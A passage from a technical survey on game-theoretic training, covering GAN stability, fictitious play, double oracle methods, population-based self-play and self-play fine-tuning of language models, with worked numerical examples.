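where $m$ is the overall average and $i$ averages to zero over either variable with the other held fixed. The symmetrised game then has the rating $b(y)-a(x)$ and the cyclic part $i(x',y)-i(x,y')$. All the cyclic behaviour comes from the interaction.

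In the earlier game $\tfrac c2x^2+xy-\tfrac c2y^2$, the rating is $-\tfrac c2(x^2+y^2)$ and the cyclic part is the disc game. If $c$ is positive, the rating is highest at the centre, so the inward spiral combines a climb up the rating with the disc game's rotation.

Near its equilibrium, the Dirac-GAN's objective is a constant minus $\tfrac12\psi\theta$, plus much smaller terms. This is a disc game scaled by one half, so agents' ratings are nearly equal and self-play can barely improve them. The R1 penalty adds $-\tfrac\gamma2\psi^2$, which depends only on the discriminator and is therefore purely transitive. It gives agents with flatter discriminators a higher rating. The same applies to image GANs, because R1 depends only on the discriminator and the real data. In this view, R1 stabilises training because it adds a transitive game to a cyclic one.

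### What the market class guarantees

Smooth markets behave better than games in general. Balduzzi and colleagues contrast them with a game whose interaction is not zero-sum, where the players' profits are $w_1w_2-\tfrac\epsilon2w_1^2$ and $w_1w_2-\tfrac\epsilon2w_2^2$ for a small positive $\epsilon$. Each player's profit is strongly concave in its own parameter, yet from $(1,1)$ both parameters grow without limit, because raising one increases the gradient for the other. Reversing the sign of the interaction term for one player makes the game a smooth market, and the parameters spiral inwards.

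Their theorems hold in continuous time. They call a stationary point stable if every small displacement immediately starts to shrink. Apart from cases with zero curvature, a stationary point of a market is stable exactly when it is a local Nash equilibrium. Players who start near enough to a stable point converge to it, whatever positive learning rate each one uses. If every player also has diminishing returns once its parameters are large, the parameters stay bounded.

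This strict sense of stability explains an apparent conflict with Berard and colleagues, who found GANs settling at points that were not local Nash equilibria. Such a point can still be stable in the ordinary sense, which allows players displaced from it to move further away at first, as long as they eventually return.

Letcher replied that bounded training need not converge. The two-player game from the earlier impossibility theorem is a smooth market, so no reasonable algorithm converges in all smooth markets. For both GANs and self-play, membership in this class therefore rules out one kind of runaway growth, but training can still cycle forever.

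### Actor-critic learning and artificial curiosity

Two other proposals treat GANs as a case of an older idea, and neither requires the players to be interchangeable. In actor-critic reinforcement learning, an actor chooses actions, a critic learns to predict the reward, and the actor trains on the critic's predictions. *Connecting Generative Adversarial Networks and Actor-Critic Methods* (Pfau and Vinyals, 2016) constructs an environment in which an actor-critic method is nearly a GAN. The actor's action sets every pixel of an image. The environment then shows the critic either that image or a real one, at random, and gives a reward of 1 if the image is real.

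A few changes make the match exact. The actor must not see the real image, or it could copy that image. The critic must use cross-entropy instead of the usual squared error, and the actor must not learn from rounds that show a real image. The actor's gradient also needs rescaling, because an actor normally maximises the critic's prediction $D$ itself. With $D=\sigma(s)$, the derivative of $D$ with respect to the score $s$ is $D(1-D)$. At $D=0.01$ this is 0.0099, about the same as for the min-max loss and 100 times smaller than for the non-saturating loss.

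The construction shows why the two networks become opponents, whereas an actor and critic normally help each other improve a true reward. Here the reward depends only on the environment's coin toss, so the actor cannot affect it and the actor's true gradient is always zero. The critic still learns which features go with a reward, and the actor moves towards them. Because the reward does not rise, the critic lowers the value it gives those features, and the actor has to move again.

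Schmidhuber (2019) traces GANs to his 1990 work on artificial curiosity. In that work, one network generates outputs and another predicts their effects, and each minimises the function that the other maximises. He describes GANs as the case in which an output's effect is 1 if it belongs to a given set and 0 otherwise. He considers actor-critic methods less closely related because they lack an explicit minimax game, and he treats self-play, which dates back to 1959, as separate.

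The comparison is exact for the generator. The predictor's cross-entropy error on a generated image is $-\log(1-D)$, so a generator that maximises this error minimises the original GAN loss. But GAN training also gives the predictor real images, which the generator did not produce. If the predictor saw only generated images, which almost never match one in the dataset, it could always answer 0 and the generator would learn nothing.

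Schmidhuber also disputes the history of predictability minimisation, a method from the early 1990s that trains an encoder to produce a code in which a predictor cannot guess any part from the others. The 2014 GAN paper described it as an optimisation problem, in contrast to the minimax game of GANs. Schmidhuber answers that it is also a minimax game, since the encoder maximises the objective that the predictor minimises. He is right, but a shared minimax form is weak evidence that the two methods are the same, because adversarial training and poker also have that form.

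### Why self-play succeeded at chess and Go

Chess and Go are not transitive games. Czarnecki and colleagues prove that Go contains a cycle of at least $2^{1000}$ strategies, each beating the one before it, with the first beating the last. In their proof, each player uses its opening moves to encode an identity number in the stones it places on its own half of the board. The players then look up which of them is supposed to win, and the other loses on purpose. Each half has 180 points, enough to transmit about 1,000 bits before the result is settled. In noughts and crosses, players can transmit 5.58 bits, enough for any pattern of results among 47 strategies. In rock-paper-scissors they can transmit none, because a single move decides the game.

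Such strategies are too weak for any serious player to use. Czarnecki and colleagues propose that real games have the shape of a spinning top. Its height represents skill, and its width represents the variety of strategies that beat one another in cycles. The top is widest at moderate skill and narrows towards the strongest play.

They tested this on nine games, including Connect Four, Go on a 3×3 board and StarCraft II. For most games, they sampled around 1,000 agents by running search programs at different depths and with different random seeds, and they added programs that tried to lose. They then computed the Nash equilibrium of all the agents, put the agents it used in the top layer, and repeated the process on the rest. The layers were largest in the middle in every real game, but in Blotto, a resource-division game devised by theorists, they kept growing with skill. This evidence is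 weakened by varying the search depth, which builds a range of skill into the sample.

Human play also has both transitive and cyclic structure, which *JiangJun* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2023) found in over 10,000 records of Xiangqi, or Chinese chess. Imperfect players can therefore form cycles even in a game of perfect information, where both players see the whole position.

The shape alone does not explain why self-play succeeds. Czarnecki and colleagues also simulated learning among their sampled agents, always adding the weakest agent that beat the current population on average. With a population of one, which is plain self-play, learning cycled in all the real games. A population of one did converge in an artificial game where Elo ratings decided every result. In the disc game, learning cycled at every population size.

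Search helps because it starts an agent at a higher level of skill. A program that looks ahead rejects moves that an opponent can refute, so it avoids much of the wide, cyclic middle. AlphaZero also trained its network to predict the moves that search preferred, which gave it a better target than whatever beat its last copy. Czarnecki and colleagues suggest that search, a suitable network design and imitation of human play all reduce the need for elaborate methods against cycles. But they infer how much of the spinning top each system explored from the complexity of its training method, so their comparison of systems illustrates the idea without testing it. In GAN training, the nearest equivalents of search are methods such as extragradient, which look only one small step ahead.

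Real wins and losses also matter. In chess, a move can cause a win, and a move that wins material helps against most opponents, so a single rating captures much of a player's skill. Popular games may have survived because of this, since Czarnecki and colleagues argue that people enjoy games in which practice improves their results. Nobody selected the GAN objective for that property. Early in training, more realistic images probably fool most discriminators, but near the solution the discriminator's response to each generator matters more than general image quality.

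GAN training also lacks the even matches that keep gradients useful in self-play. A chess agent playing its copy faces an opponent of its own strength in both colours, but nothing in the GAN objective keeps the generator and discriminator equally strong. In the symmetrised game, an agent always ties with its copy overall, but it can do so by winning easily as discriminator and losing just as badly as generator. The min-max generator then receives almost no gradient.

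Still, the results of GAN training and self-play differ less than their reputations suggest. Gradient penalties have made GAN training much more stable, and strong self-play agents can have serious weaknesses. Human players found ways to exploit OpenAI Five, and the developers of AlphaStar, a StarCraft II system, trained opponents specifically to find flaws in its main agents.

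## Does it help to train against many opponents at once?

Training against many opponents helps when they expose different weaknesses, or when strategies beat one another in cycles. In GAN training, a single discriminator with a good penalty often does about as well as several and needs less computation.

Every method in this section trains a model on a weighted average of its losses against several opponents,

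$$\sum_i w_i f_i(x),\qquad w_i\ge0,\quad \sum_i w_i=1.$$

The weights on the opponents are both scalarisation weights and the opponent's mixed strategy. Methods differ in where the opponents come from and how they set the weights. Plain self-play is the extreme case, with all the weight on the newest copy of the agent.

### Several discriminators at the same time

Durugkar, Gemp and Mahadevan (2016), in *Generative Multi-Adversarial Networks*, trained one generator against two or five discriminators. Each discriminator maximises its own GAN objective $V_i$, and the generator minimises an average with the weights

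$$w_i=\frac{e^{\lambda V_i}}{\sum_j e^{\lambda V_j}}.$$

At $\lambda=0$ all the weights are equal, which gives linear scalarisation. As $\lambda$ grows, the weight shifts to the discriminator that currently best separates real from generated images, and the objective approaches worst-case scalarisation.

The min-max problem requires training against the worst case, but Durugkar and colleagues argue that this can be too harsh. If a discriminator rejects every generated image, the generator learns which images to stop producing, but not which to produce instead. With the original GAN loss, the generator's gradient through a discriminator's score is proportional to $D$, the probability the discriminator gives that the image is real. If four discriminators give an image a 1% chance of being real and a fifth gives it 50%, the average gradient is about 0.11 in size, compared with 0.01 from a strict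 discriminator alone. The method could therefore use the original loss instead of the non-saturating one.

In one version, $\lambda$ is trained along with the generator, whose objective includes a small reward for a larger value. On MNIST, $\lambda$ first fell and then gradually rose. With five discriminators, this version settled in about half as many iterations as an ordinary GAN. It also had the highest total score, 0.127, when generators were tested against each other's discriminators. Equal weights scored 0.007, the strictest discriminator alone −0.034, and a single discriminator with the non-saturating loss −0.122. However, many of the differences between versions were no larger than the variation between runs. Albuquerque and colleagues note that equal weights gave the best results in most of the tests that Durugkar and colleagues ran with inception scores and their own metric.

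Identical discriminators would add little, so Durugkar and colleagues varied their depth and dropout. In 2017, Behnam Neyshabur and colleagues gave each discriminator a different fixed, lower-dimensional random projection of the image. Real and generated images are harder to tell apart after projection, so the discriminators are less likely to become so accurate early in training that the generator gets no useful gradient. The generator minimised the unweighted average of its losses against all the discriminators. With enough projections, the generator's distribution provably converges to that of the data.

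A plain average can still hide a poor result on one projection behind good results on the others. Albuquerque and colleagues therefore use the loss

$$-\sum_k\log(\eta-l_k),$$

where $l_k$ is the generator's loss against discriminator $k$ and $\eta$ is larger than every $l_k$. With two discriminators, $(\eta-l_1)(\eta-l_2)$ is the area of a rectangle between the point $(l_1,l_2)$ and the corner $(\eta,\eta)$. Minimising the loss maximises this area, or its higher-dimensional equivalent, which gives hypervolume maximisation its name. The gradient weights each discriminator in proportion to $1/(\eta-l_k)$, the rule that Miranda and Von Zuben used for training examples.

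If $\eta$ stays fixed while the losses shrink toward zero, the weighting approaches a plain average. With $\eta=3$, losses of 1 and 2 get weights of 1/3 and 2/3, but losses of 0.1 and 0.2 get weights of 0.49 and 0.51. Albuquerque and colleagues avoid this by setting $\eta$ to a fixed multiple of the largest current loss. A multiple of 1.5 gives weights of 1/3 and 2/3 in both cases.

### One step with two discriminators

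Suppose the generator's losses are $l_1=1$ and $l_2=2$, with gradients $(1,0)$ and $(-1,1)$. The gradients conflict, because a step against either one alone raises the other loss. If each rule fixes its weights and takes a small step against the weighted gradient, the losses change at these rates:

| Rule | Weights | Change in $l_1$ | Change in $l_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 0.50, 0.50 | 0 | −0.50 |
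| Hypervolume, $\eta=3$ | 0.33, 0.67 | +0.33 | −1.00 |
| Softmax, $\lambda=1$ | 0.27, 0.73 | +0.46 | −1.19 |
| Largest loss only | 0, 1 | +1.00 | −2.00 |
| Multiple gradient descent | 0.60, 0.40 | −0.20 | −0.20 |

Only multiple gradient descent, which uses the shortest weighted average of the gradients, lowers both losses. Its weights don't depend on which loss is larger, and here it gives the smaller loss more weight. The hypervolume and softmax rules lower the larger loss, as a min-max problem requires, but raise the smaller one.

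In experiments on MNIST with eight discriminators, multiple gradient descent nevertheless produced the best images by FID. Hypervolume maximisation came second, ahead of the plain average and softmax weighting. Multiple gradient descent was about seven times slower than hypervolume maximisation because it solves a small optimisation problem before every step, and Albuquerque and colleagues did not run it on larger datasets. The results also suggest that closeness to Pareto stationarity is a poor guide to image quality. By the end, the weighted gradients of all the methods had similar lengths, so all were about equally close to Pareto stationarity, but their images differed in quality.

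On CIFAR10 images enlarged to 64 pixels, hypervolume maximisation did better than averaging or softmax weighting, and results improved with more discriminators. The comparison with softmax weighting is harder to interpret because the paper gives two versions of it, one of which favours the weakest discriminator instead of the strongest.

Going from one discriminator to 24 in a basic convolutional GAN (DCGAN) lowered a version of FID based on a CIFAR10 classifier from 4.22 to 1.89, but raised the computation per training step about sixfold and the memory from 1.3 to 5.7 gigabytes. The discriminators can train in parallel, which reduces the waiting time but not the total computation. On MNIST, more discriminators also made the result less sensitive to the initial weights and the choice of $\eta$.

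### Fictitious play

Opponents can also come from earlier rounds. In fictitious play, which George Brown introduced in 1951, each player starts every round by choosing the best response to all of the opponent's past choices, weighted equally.

In rock-paper-scissors, each player can keep a running total of what each option would have earned against the opponent's past choices, and then play the option with the highest total. Suppose both players start with rock and break ties in the order rock, paper, scissors. They then always make the same choice:

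| Round | Choice | Total for rock | Total for paper | Total for scissors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | rock | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| 2 | paper | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | paper | −2 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | paper | −3 | 1 | 2 |
| 5 | scissors | −2 | 0 | 2 |
| 9 | scissors | 2 | −4 | 2 |

The players choose rock once, then paper three times, scissors five times, rock seven times, and so on. *Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play* (Wang, 2025) gives exact formulas for this pattern. After 900 rounds, each player has chosen rock 280 times, paper 300 times and scissors 320 times. The duality gap of the average strategies falls from 0.44 after nine rounds to 0.044 after 900, so a tenfold improvement takes a hundred times as many rounds. The average strategy approaches the equal mixture, but each player's current choice is always a single option that the opponent could beat.

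Responding only to the newest copy would also average out to the equilibrium in this game, because the players would go through rock, paper and scissors equally often, and that is the equilibrium mixture when every win counts the same. If rock's win over scissors counts double, the equilibrium becomes 1/4 rock, 1/2 paper and 1/4 scissors, which fictitious play approaches. A player who always responds to the newest copy still uses each option a third of the time, so an opponent who always plays rock gains 1/3 per round on average.

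### How fast fictitious play converges

Julia Robinson proved in 1951 that the average strategies in fictitious play converge to equilibrium in every finite zero-sum game. But her proof gives only a very weak general bound on the rate. If the two players have $m$ and $n$ options, the gap shrinks at least as fast as $t^{-1/(m+n-2)}$. In 1959, Samuel Karlin conjectured that the true rate was $t^{-1/2}$, as in rock-paper-scissors.

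Karlin's conjecture is false. In *A Counter-Example to Karlin's Strong Conjecture for Fictitious Play*, Daskalakis and Pan (2014) showed that the gap can shrink as slowly as $t^{-1/n}$ when each player has $n$ options. Their example relies on an adversary who breaks ties in the least helpful way. This left open a weaker version of the conjecture, in which players break ties by a fixed rule or no ties occur. Wang disproved that version too, using a game with ten options per player and no ties after the first round, in which the gap shrinks only as $t^{-1/3}$.

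In a symmetric zero-sum game where both players make the same choices, the gap is twice the highest running total divided by the number of rounds. In rock-paper-scissors, the highest total is $2k$ after $9k^2$ rounds, so the gap shrinks like $t^{-1/2}$. Wang's game links three copies of rock-paper-scissors so that play stays in one copy for a long time before moving to the next. The highest total then grows like $k^2$ while the number of rounds grows like $k^3$, so the gap shrinks more slowly, like $t^{-1/3}$.

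Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono (2026), in *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play*, showed in November that the rate can be slower still. They start from rock-paper-scissors and repeatedly add options that reset the differences between the running totals, so long stretches of play from the smaller game can repeat at a higher total. For every $k\ge2$, the resulting game has $(k+1)^2-5$ options per player, and its gap shrinks as $t^{-1/k}$. A tenfold improvement takes 10,000 times as many rounds with 20 options, and 100 million times as many with 76. No ties occur after a prescribed first choice. They developed the construction with help from ChatGPT and Gemini, and a computer has checked the proof in Lean.

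So no single power of $t$ bounds the gap in every game. Karlin's rate does hold in some families of games, including generalised forms of rock-paper-scissors with suitable starting conditions. Abernethy, Lai and Wibisono (2019) proved it in *Fast Convergence of Fictitious Play for Diagonal Payoff Matrices* for games where the payoff is zero unless the players' choices match, if the players break ties in a fixed order. It is still unknown which other games have this rate.

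Much of the slowness comes from taking finite steps. *Do Not Discretize, Optimize* (2026) reports that in continuous time, the gap shrinks in proportion to $1/T$ after time $T$. The paper also lists newer variants, including anticipatory fictitious play, in which each player responds to the history plus the opponent's predicted next choice. Extragradient makes a similar correction to gradient descent-ascent.

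### Double oracle

The double oracle algorithm weights past strategies by how useful they are. Each player keeps a set of strategies. In every round, the algorithm computes an equilibrium of the game restricted to these sets, finds each player's best response to the opponent's equilibrium mixture, and adds these responses to the sets. It stops when neither response improves its player's payoff.

In rock-paper-scissors, suppose both sets start with only rock. The best response is paper. In the game with rock and paper, the equilibrium is always to play paper, so the next best response is scissors. With all three options, the equilibrium is the equal mixture, no response gains anything, and the algorithm stops. It finds the exact equilibrium in three rounds, whereas fictitious play still had a gap of 0.044 after 900 rounds. The algorithm also needs only three rounds when rock's win counts double,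 because it recalculates the weights.

The algorithm always terminates in a finite game, since each round before the last adds at least one new strategy, but the number of rounds can be enormous. Zhang and Sandholm (2024), in *Exponential Lower Bounds on the Double Oracle Algorithm in Zero-Sum Games*, construct a game in which each player picks a number with $k$ binary digits. The player with the larger number wins one point, or two if it is larger by exactly one. At equilibrium, both players choose the largest possible number, but the best response never exceeds the largest number already in the opponent's mixture by more than one. From a random start, the algorithm therefore climbs one number at a time and takes on the order of $2^k$ rounds on average. With 20 digits, that is on the order of a million rounds, even though the game can be described as a short sequence of moves with at most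 about 20 states per digit position.

This game has no cycles, since the larger number always wins. The algorithm is slow because the most profitable improvement is always the smallest one. Zhang and Sandholm note that in practice, tens or hundreds of rounds are usually enough for strong play, even in very large games. Their bound for tree-form games, such as poker, also depends on the algorithm making unfavourable choices whenever several equilibria or best responses are available.

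### GANs that train against their past

Fictitious play suits GANs because the original objective is linear in the generator's distribution. If past generators had distributions $p_1,\dots,p_n$ with average $\bar p$, then

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n V(p_i,D)=V(\bar p,D).$$

A discriminator that trains against all the past generators equally is therefore training against one generator with the average distribution.

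*Fictitious GAN* (Ge, Xia and colleagues, 2018) illustrates this with data that are ones a quarter of the time and zeros otherwise. A generator that responds only to the latest discriminator alternates between producing all ones and all zeros, as in the earlier example of mode collapse. With fictitious play, each new generator still produces only one of the two values, but the average over generators approaches the data distribution. Ge and colleagues prove that if both players find exact best responses at every round, this average approaches the data distribution in general, and the discriminator's output approaches 1/2.

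The theorem applies to the average of all the generators, so the last one alone may be poor. Neural networks also can't be trained to exact best responses, and Ge and colleagues could store only five models in their image experiments because of memory limits. Each update trains only one network, but the generator's update has to pass its images through every stored discriminator.

The reported gains from fictitious play are weak evidence that it helps. On CIFAR10, a DCGAN trained with fictitious play had an inception score of 6.63, compared with a published DCGAN score of 6.16. But Ge and colleagues' own DCGAN reached 6.72 without fictitious play. With class labels, the score was 7.27 ± 0.10, compared with a published 7.16 ± 0.10. Fictitious play did cover all eight clusters in a synthetic dataset on which ordinary GANs miss some.

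*DO-GAN* (Aung, Wang and colleagues, 2021) applies the double oracle algorithm. It stores generators and discriminators and records the loss of every pair in a table. Linear programming, which is fast for a small table, then finds how much weight each stored network gets at equilibrium. A new generator trains against the weighted discriminators, and a new discriminator against the weighted generators.

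Storing every network soon takes too much memory, so Aung and colleagues tested two shortcuts. In the first, each player keeps about ten networks and discards those with the least weight. In the second, each player keeps only its two latest versions and penalises changes to the weights that mattered most for earlier tasks. The FIDs on CIFAR10 were:

| Base GAN | Ordinary training | Ten networks per player | Two versions per player |
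|---|---|---|---|
| DCGAN | 37.66 | 22.25 | 21.50 |
| SNGAN | 25.50 | 18.20 | 19.57 |
| SGAN | 24.83 | 16.56 | 16.07 |

SNGAN limits how steeply the discriminator can respond to its input, and SGAN uses a stack of generators and discriminators. The improvements are much larger than those of Fictitious GAN, but not all of them come from the double oracle algorithm. DCGAN with only the penalty on weight changes had an FID of 25.51, so the penalty alone accounts for about three-quarters of the improvement from 37.66 to 21.50.

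The shortcuts also remove the convergence guarantee. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, a player who can store only two strategies cannot represent the equilibrium. In Aung and colleagues' tests, training did not converge with five stored networks per player and took a long time with 15.

Training SGAN on CIFAR10 took 143 GPU hours, while the double oracle versions took 119 and 98. But ordinary SGAN ran for a fixed 500 epochs, and the double oracle versions stopped after 288 and 236. Each double oracle epoch took about 44% longer, so the saving depends on when the ordinary run could have stopped.

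Aung, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Double Oracle Neural Architecture Search for Game Theoretic Deep Learning Models*, extend the double oracle algorithm to adversarial training, where a mixture of classifiers faces an attacker. They also vary the classifiers' architectures, using an automatic search to choose them, and report greater robustness to one-step and PGD attacks than the base architectures have. Stronger attacks would be a better test, because PGD alone can overstate robustness.

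### How many generators does an equilibrium need?

These methods look for an equilibrium in mixed strategies because there may be no equilibrium between a single generator and a single discriminator. An exact mixed equilibrium could involve infinitely many networks. In 2017, Sanjeev Arora and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, a finite mixture of generators and discriminators is enough for an approximate equilibrium.

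We can draw $T$ networks at random from the exact mixture and weight them equally. Against any one opponent, their average loss differs from the exact mixture's by an amount of order $1/\sqrt T$. Keeping this difference below $\varepsilon$ against every possible opponent at once requires $T$ to grow roughly in proportion to $p/\varepsilon^2$, where $p$ is the number of parameters in a network. With a million parameters and $\varepsilon=0.1$, that is about 100 million networks, before constant and logarithmic factors. The theorem therefore guarantees a finite mixture, but one far too large to train.

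Practical mixtures are much smaller and lack the guarantee. Aung and colleagues point out that Arora and colleagues' training method, MIX+GAN, may not converge to a mixed equilibrium. In the comparison that Ge and colleagues compiled, MIX+GAN raised a Wasserstein GAN's inception score on CIFAR10 from 3.82 to 4.04, but the mixture used class labels and the single GAN did not.

### Populations in self-play

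Marc Lanctot and colleagues applied the double oracle idea to deep reinforcement learning in 2017 with policy-space response oracles (PSRO). The algorithm keeps a population of agents, measures how well they do against one another, and trains a new agent against a weighted mixture of them. Since reinforcement learning finds only an approximate best response, the double oracle guarantee no longer applies. Zhang and Sandholm report successful uses of such methods in the board game Barrage Stratego and in StarCraft.

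Balduzzi and colleagues compared three ways of weighting the opponents. The uniform version gives every past agent the same weight, as in fictitious play. The Nash version uses the equilibrium mixture of the current population, as in double oracle. The rectified Nash version trains each agent in the equilibrium mixture only against the agents it beats or ties with, using their equilibrium weights.

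The rectified version addresses a limitation of the Nash version, which the disc game illustrates. Suppose agents A, B and C are at distance 1 from the centre, and A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Their equilibrium mixture is equivalent to an agent at the centre, which no agent can beat, so the Nash version has no basis for adding another agent.

In the rectified version, A trains only against B, which it beats. If A is at $(1,0)$ and B at $(-0.5,0.87)$, the gradient for A is $(0.87,0.5)$, and a step of size 0.1 moves A from a distance of 1 from the origin to about 1.09. Training A against C, which beats it, would move it inwards to about 0.91. Balduzzi and colleagues therefore have agents build on their strengths and ignore their weaknesses, so that the population spreads out.

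This goal goes beyond solving the min-max problem. The original three agents can already secure a tie on average, and the wider population cannot improve on that against a perfect opponent. It can, however, win by more against an opponent with a weakness. Balduzzi and colleagues measure this with effective diversity,

$$\sum_{i,j}p_ip_j\max\big(\phi(v_i,v_j),0\big),$$

where $p$ is the population's equilibrium mixture. For rock, paper and scissors it is 1/3, and if one agent beats all the others it is 0. The danger is that the algorithm can fill the population with specialists whose tricks each work against only one opponent.

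Balduzzi and colleagues experimented on two games with many cycles. In Colonel Blotto, each player divides 10 coins among three areas and wins each area where they have more coins than their opponent. Whoever wins the most areas wins the game. In differentiable Lotto, each player places servers on a plane to attract nine customers, who divide themselves among the servers according to distance. Every method trained for the same number of rounds. To compare two populations, the researchers let each side choose its best mixture of agents and calculated the result when the two mixtures played each other.

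The rectified version won in both games across a wide range of training budgets. The uniform and Nash versions performed about equally well, and self-play did worst. But the comparison used only the final agent from self-play, and whole populations from the other methods. When Balduzzi and colleagues kept every agent self-play produced, it still did worst in Lotto, though by a smaller margin, and in Blotto it slightly outperformed the uniform and Nash versions. Self-play's poor result in Blotto therefore came largely from discarding its earlier agents.

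The training budget also left out the games needed to evaluate the agents against one another. A group of 100 agents has 4,950 pairs, and estimating the result for each pair can take many games.

### Populations of generators and discriminators

Coevolutionary GANs keep populations of generators and discriminators and select which networks survive. *Multi-population GAN Training* (Casas and Toutouh, 2025) compares ways of making this selection. In each generation, the algorithm selects networks from both populations, pairs generators and discriminators at random, trains each pair for five epochs, and chooses the next populations. One version always replaces the parents with the best of the newly trained networks. Two others choose from the parents and the new networks together, either by keeping the best overall or by holding small tournaments. A fourth trains random pairs without selection.

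Full replacement did best. On a dataset of four separate clusters, its median run found all four in eight of nine settings. The median run found at most two clusters when parents could survive, and one without selection. On MNIST, with five parents and five new networks, the median FID was 46.1 for full replacement, 48.5 for tournaments and 50.2 when the best networks always survived. Casas and Toutouh attribute the poor results of always keeping the best networks to a loss of variety. Fictitious play also keeps old networks, but as opponents rather than parents, so it does not lose variety in the same way.

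On MNIST, selection made little difference beyond this. Populations of five without selection had an FID of 46.6, almost as good as the 46.1 for full replacement. The best result, 44.1, came from doubling the number of new networks per generation, which also doubled the training budget. The study includes no results for a single GAN, so it compares ways of managing a population but does not show that a population is worth the extra computation.

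### When one opponent is enough

In theory, GANs have little need for several discriminators if the networks are large enough. Against a fixed generator, all discriminators that see whole images have the same best response, so perfectly trained copies would agree and the weight given to each would not matter. A single discriminator that averages the outputs of several also does at least as well as picking one of them at random, because the GAN objective is concave in $D$. For example, if two discriminators give a real image probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 of being real, their average log-probability is −1.20, whereas the log of their average probability is −0.69. Similarly, one large generator can imitate a mixture of generators by using part of its noise input to choose which one to copy.

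Extra discriminators help because real networks have limited capacity and are trained imperfectly, and other remedies can address the same problems. On CIFAR10 at its original size, Albuquerque and colleagues got an FID of 27.74 with 24 discriminators and hypervolume maximisation, and 27.93 with their own version of SNGAN, which has one discriminator. The published SNGAN result, 25.5, was better than both.

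On StackedMNIST, several methods found all 1,000 modes:

| Method | Discriminators | Modes found | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| DCGAN | 1 | 99 | 3.400 |
| Hypervolume maximisation | 8 | 777 | 1.115 |
| Hypervolume maximisation | 24 | 1,000 | 0.084 |
| R3GAN's loss, with R1 and R2 | 1 | 1,000 | 0.078 |
| PacGAN | 1 | 1,000 | 0.060 |

PacGAN's discriminator classifies two images together, so it can detect when a generator keeps producing similar ones. The networks and test procedures differed, so the small gaps between the last three rows don't show which method is better. Still, changing a single discriminator's input or penalising its slope was enough to recover every mode.

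In self-play, the value of a population depends on how cyclic the game is. In a purely transitive game, the equilibrium mixture puts all its weight on the best agent, so Balduzzi and colleagues' Nash version reduces to ordinary self-play. In rock-paper-scissors, which is cyclic, a player needs a mixture of moves. A single network can represent one by choosing moves at random, but self-play may cycle around the right probabilities without settling on them. A population with equilibrium weights can represent the mixture even if none of its members does.

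## How do language models combine the two kinds of training?

The same kind of neural network can both write text and judge it, so a language model can be either the generator or the discriminator in a GAN-style game. In some methods, a model trains against earlier copies of itself. In others, one model writes while a second judges or attacks it. Continuing to train the opponent usually works better than freezing it, but the gain varies widely. Most of these methods also need a way to keep training stable, such as a constraint that keeps the model close to a reference model, or a store of old answers.

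### Self-play fine-tuning

A language model assigns a probability to every possible answer to a text called a prompt. Fine-tuning trains an existing model further, for instance on example prompts with human answers. Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models*, added a self-play stage called SPIN, which they believe was the first use of self-play to improve a large language model. In each round, a frozen copy of the model answers the same prompts. A new copy trains to tell the human answers from the frozen copy's answers, and is then frozen as the opponent for the next round.

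For a given prompt, let $p_{\text{data}}(a)$ be the probability that a human gives answer $a$, and $p_t(a)$ the probability that the frozen copy does. A discriminator $f$ should score a human answer $a$ above a copy's answer $a'$, so it minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\ell\big(f(a)-f(a')\big)\big],\qquad \ell(s)=\log(1+e^{-s}).$$

The next generator $p$ should get high scores without moving too far from $p_t$, so it maximises

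$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim p}[f(a)]-\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,p_t).$$

The solution is $p(a)\propto p_t(a)\,e^{f(a)/\lambda}$. Solving this for $f$ gives $f(a)=\lambda\log\big(p(a)/p_t(a)\big)$, plus a constant that cancels when two answers to the same prompt are compared. Chen and colleagues therefore allow only discriminators of this form, with the model in training, $p_\theta$, in place of $p$:

$$L(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\left[\ell\left(\lambda\log\frac{p_\theta(a)}{p_t(a)}-\lambda\log\frac{p_\theta(a')}{p_t(a')}\right)\right].$$

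Here the generator and discriminator are the same model, $p_\theta$, so training the discriminator also produces the next generator. In the symmetrised GAN described earlier, each agent had a separate network for each role.

The human distribution is the fixed point of this process. If the copy answers exactly as humans do, then $a$ and $a'$ have the same distribution, and the difference in their scores averages zero for every discriminator. Since $\ell$ is convex, the average loss is at least $\ell(0)=\log2$ by Jensen's inequality, and the model achieves this minimum by staying as it is. If the two distributions differ, a model that matches the human one scores human answers higher on average than the copy's. With a small enough $\lambda$, its loss is below $\log2$, so the frozen copy is not optimal.

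The size of each move also depends on $\lambda$. The best unrestricted score is $\log(p_{\text{data}}/p_t)$ plus a constant, so if the network can represent the result and training finds the exact minimum, the next copy is

$$p_{t+1}(a)\ \propto\ p_t(a)\left(\frac{p_{\text{data}}(a)}{p_t(a)}\right)^{1/\lambda}.$$

Suppose humans choose answer A 80% of the time and answer B otherwise, while the copy chooses each answer half the time. With $\lambda=2$, the copy's probability of choosing A rises to 67% after one round and 74% after two. With $\lambda=1$, it reaches 80% in one round. With $\lambda=1/2$, it alternates between 94% and 50% forever, and with smaller values the swings grow. Exact SPIN can therefore oscillate, although real training makes only a limited number of passes over the data each round. Chen and colleagues note that a larger $\lambda$ makes training more stable.

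SPIN raised a seven-billion-parameter model's average score on six standard tests from 58.14 to 63.16 over four rounds. The first round added 2.66 points, the second 1.32, and the last two together about 1.0. Further ordinary fine-tuning on the full example set added less than 1%. From the second round on, SPIN also beat a version of the model trained on about 62,000 additional preference judgements.

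The shrinking gains fit the theory, because SPIN's target is a fixed set of examples and a model at its fixed point only matches them. A chess program, by contrast, can surpass every player it has seen. The "human" answers in this experiment came from OpenAI's chatbot models, so the result is closer to a small model learning from a larger one. Later systems mostly use a separate network for the discriminator or attacker and update both networks throughout training.

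### Preferences that form a cycle

Reinforcement learning from human feedback replaces the example answers with people's judgements. People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns from these comparisons to give each answer a score $r$, and the language model is trained to produce answers with higher scores. Researchers usually assume that people prefer $a$ to $b$ with probability $\sigma(r(a)-r(b))$. This is the Elo formula from chess, so it treats preferences as a transitive game.

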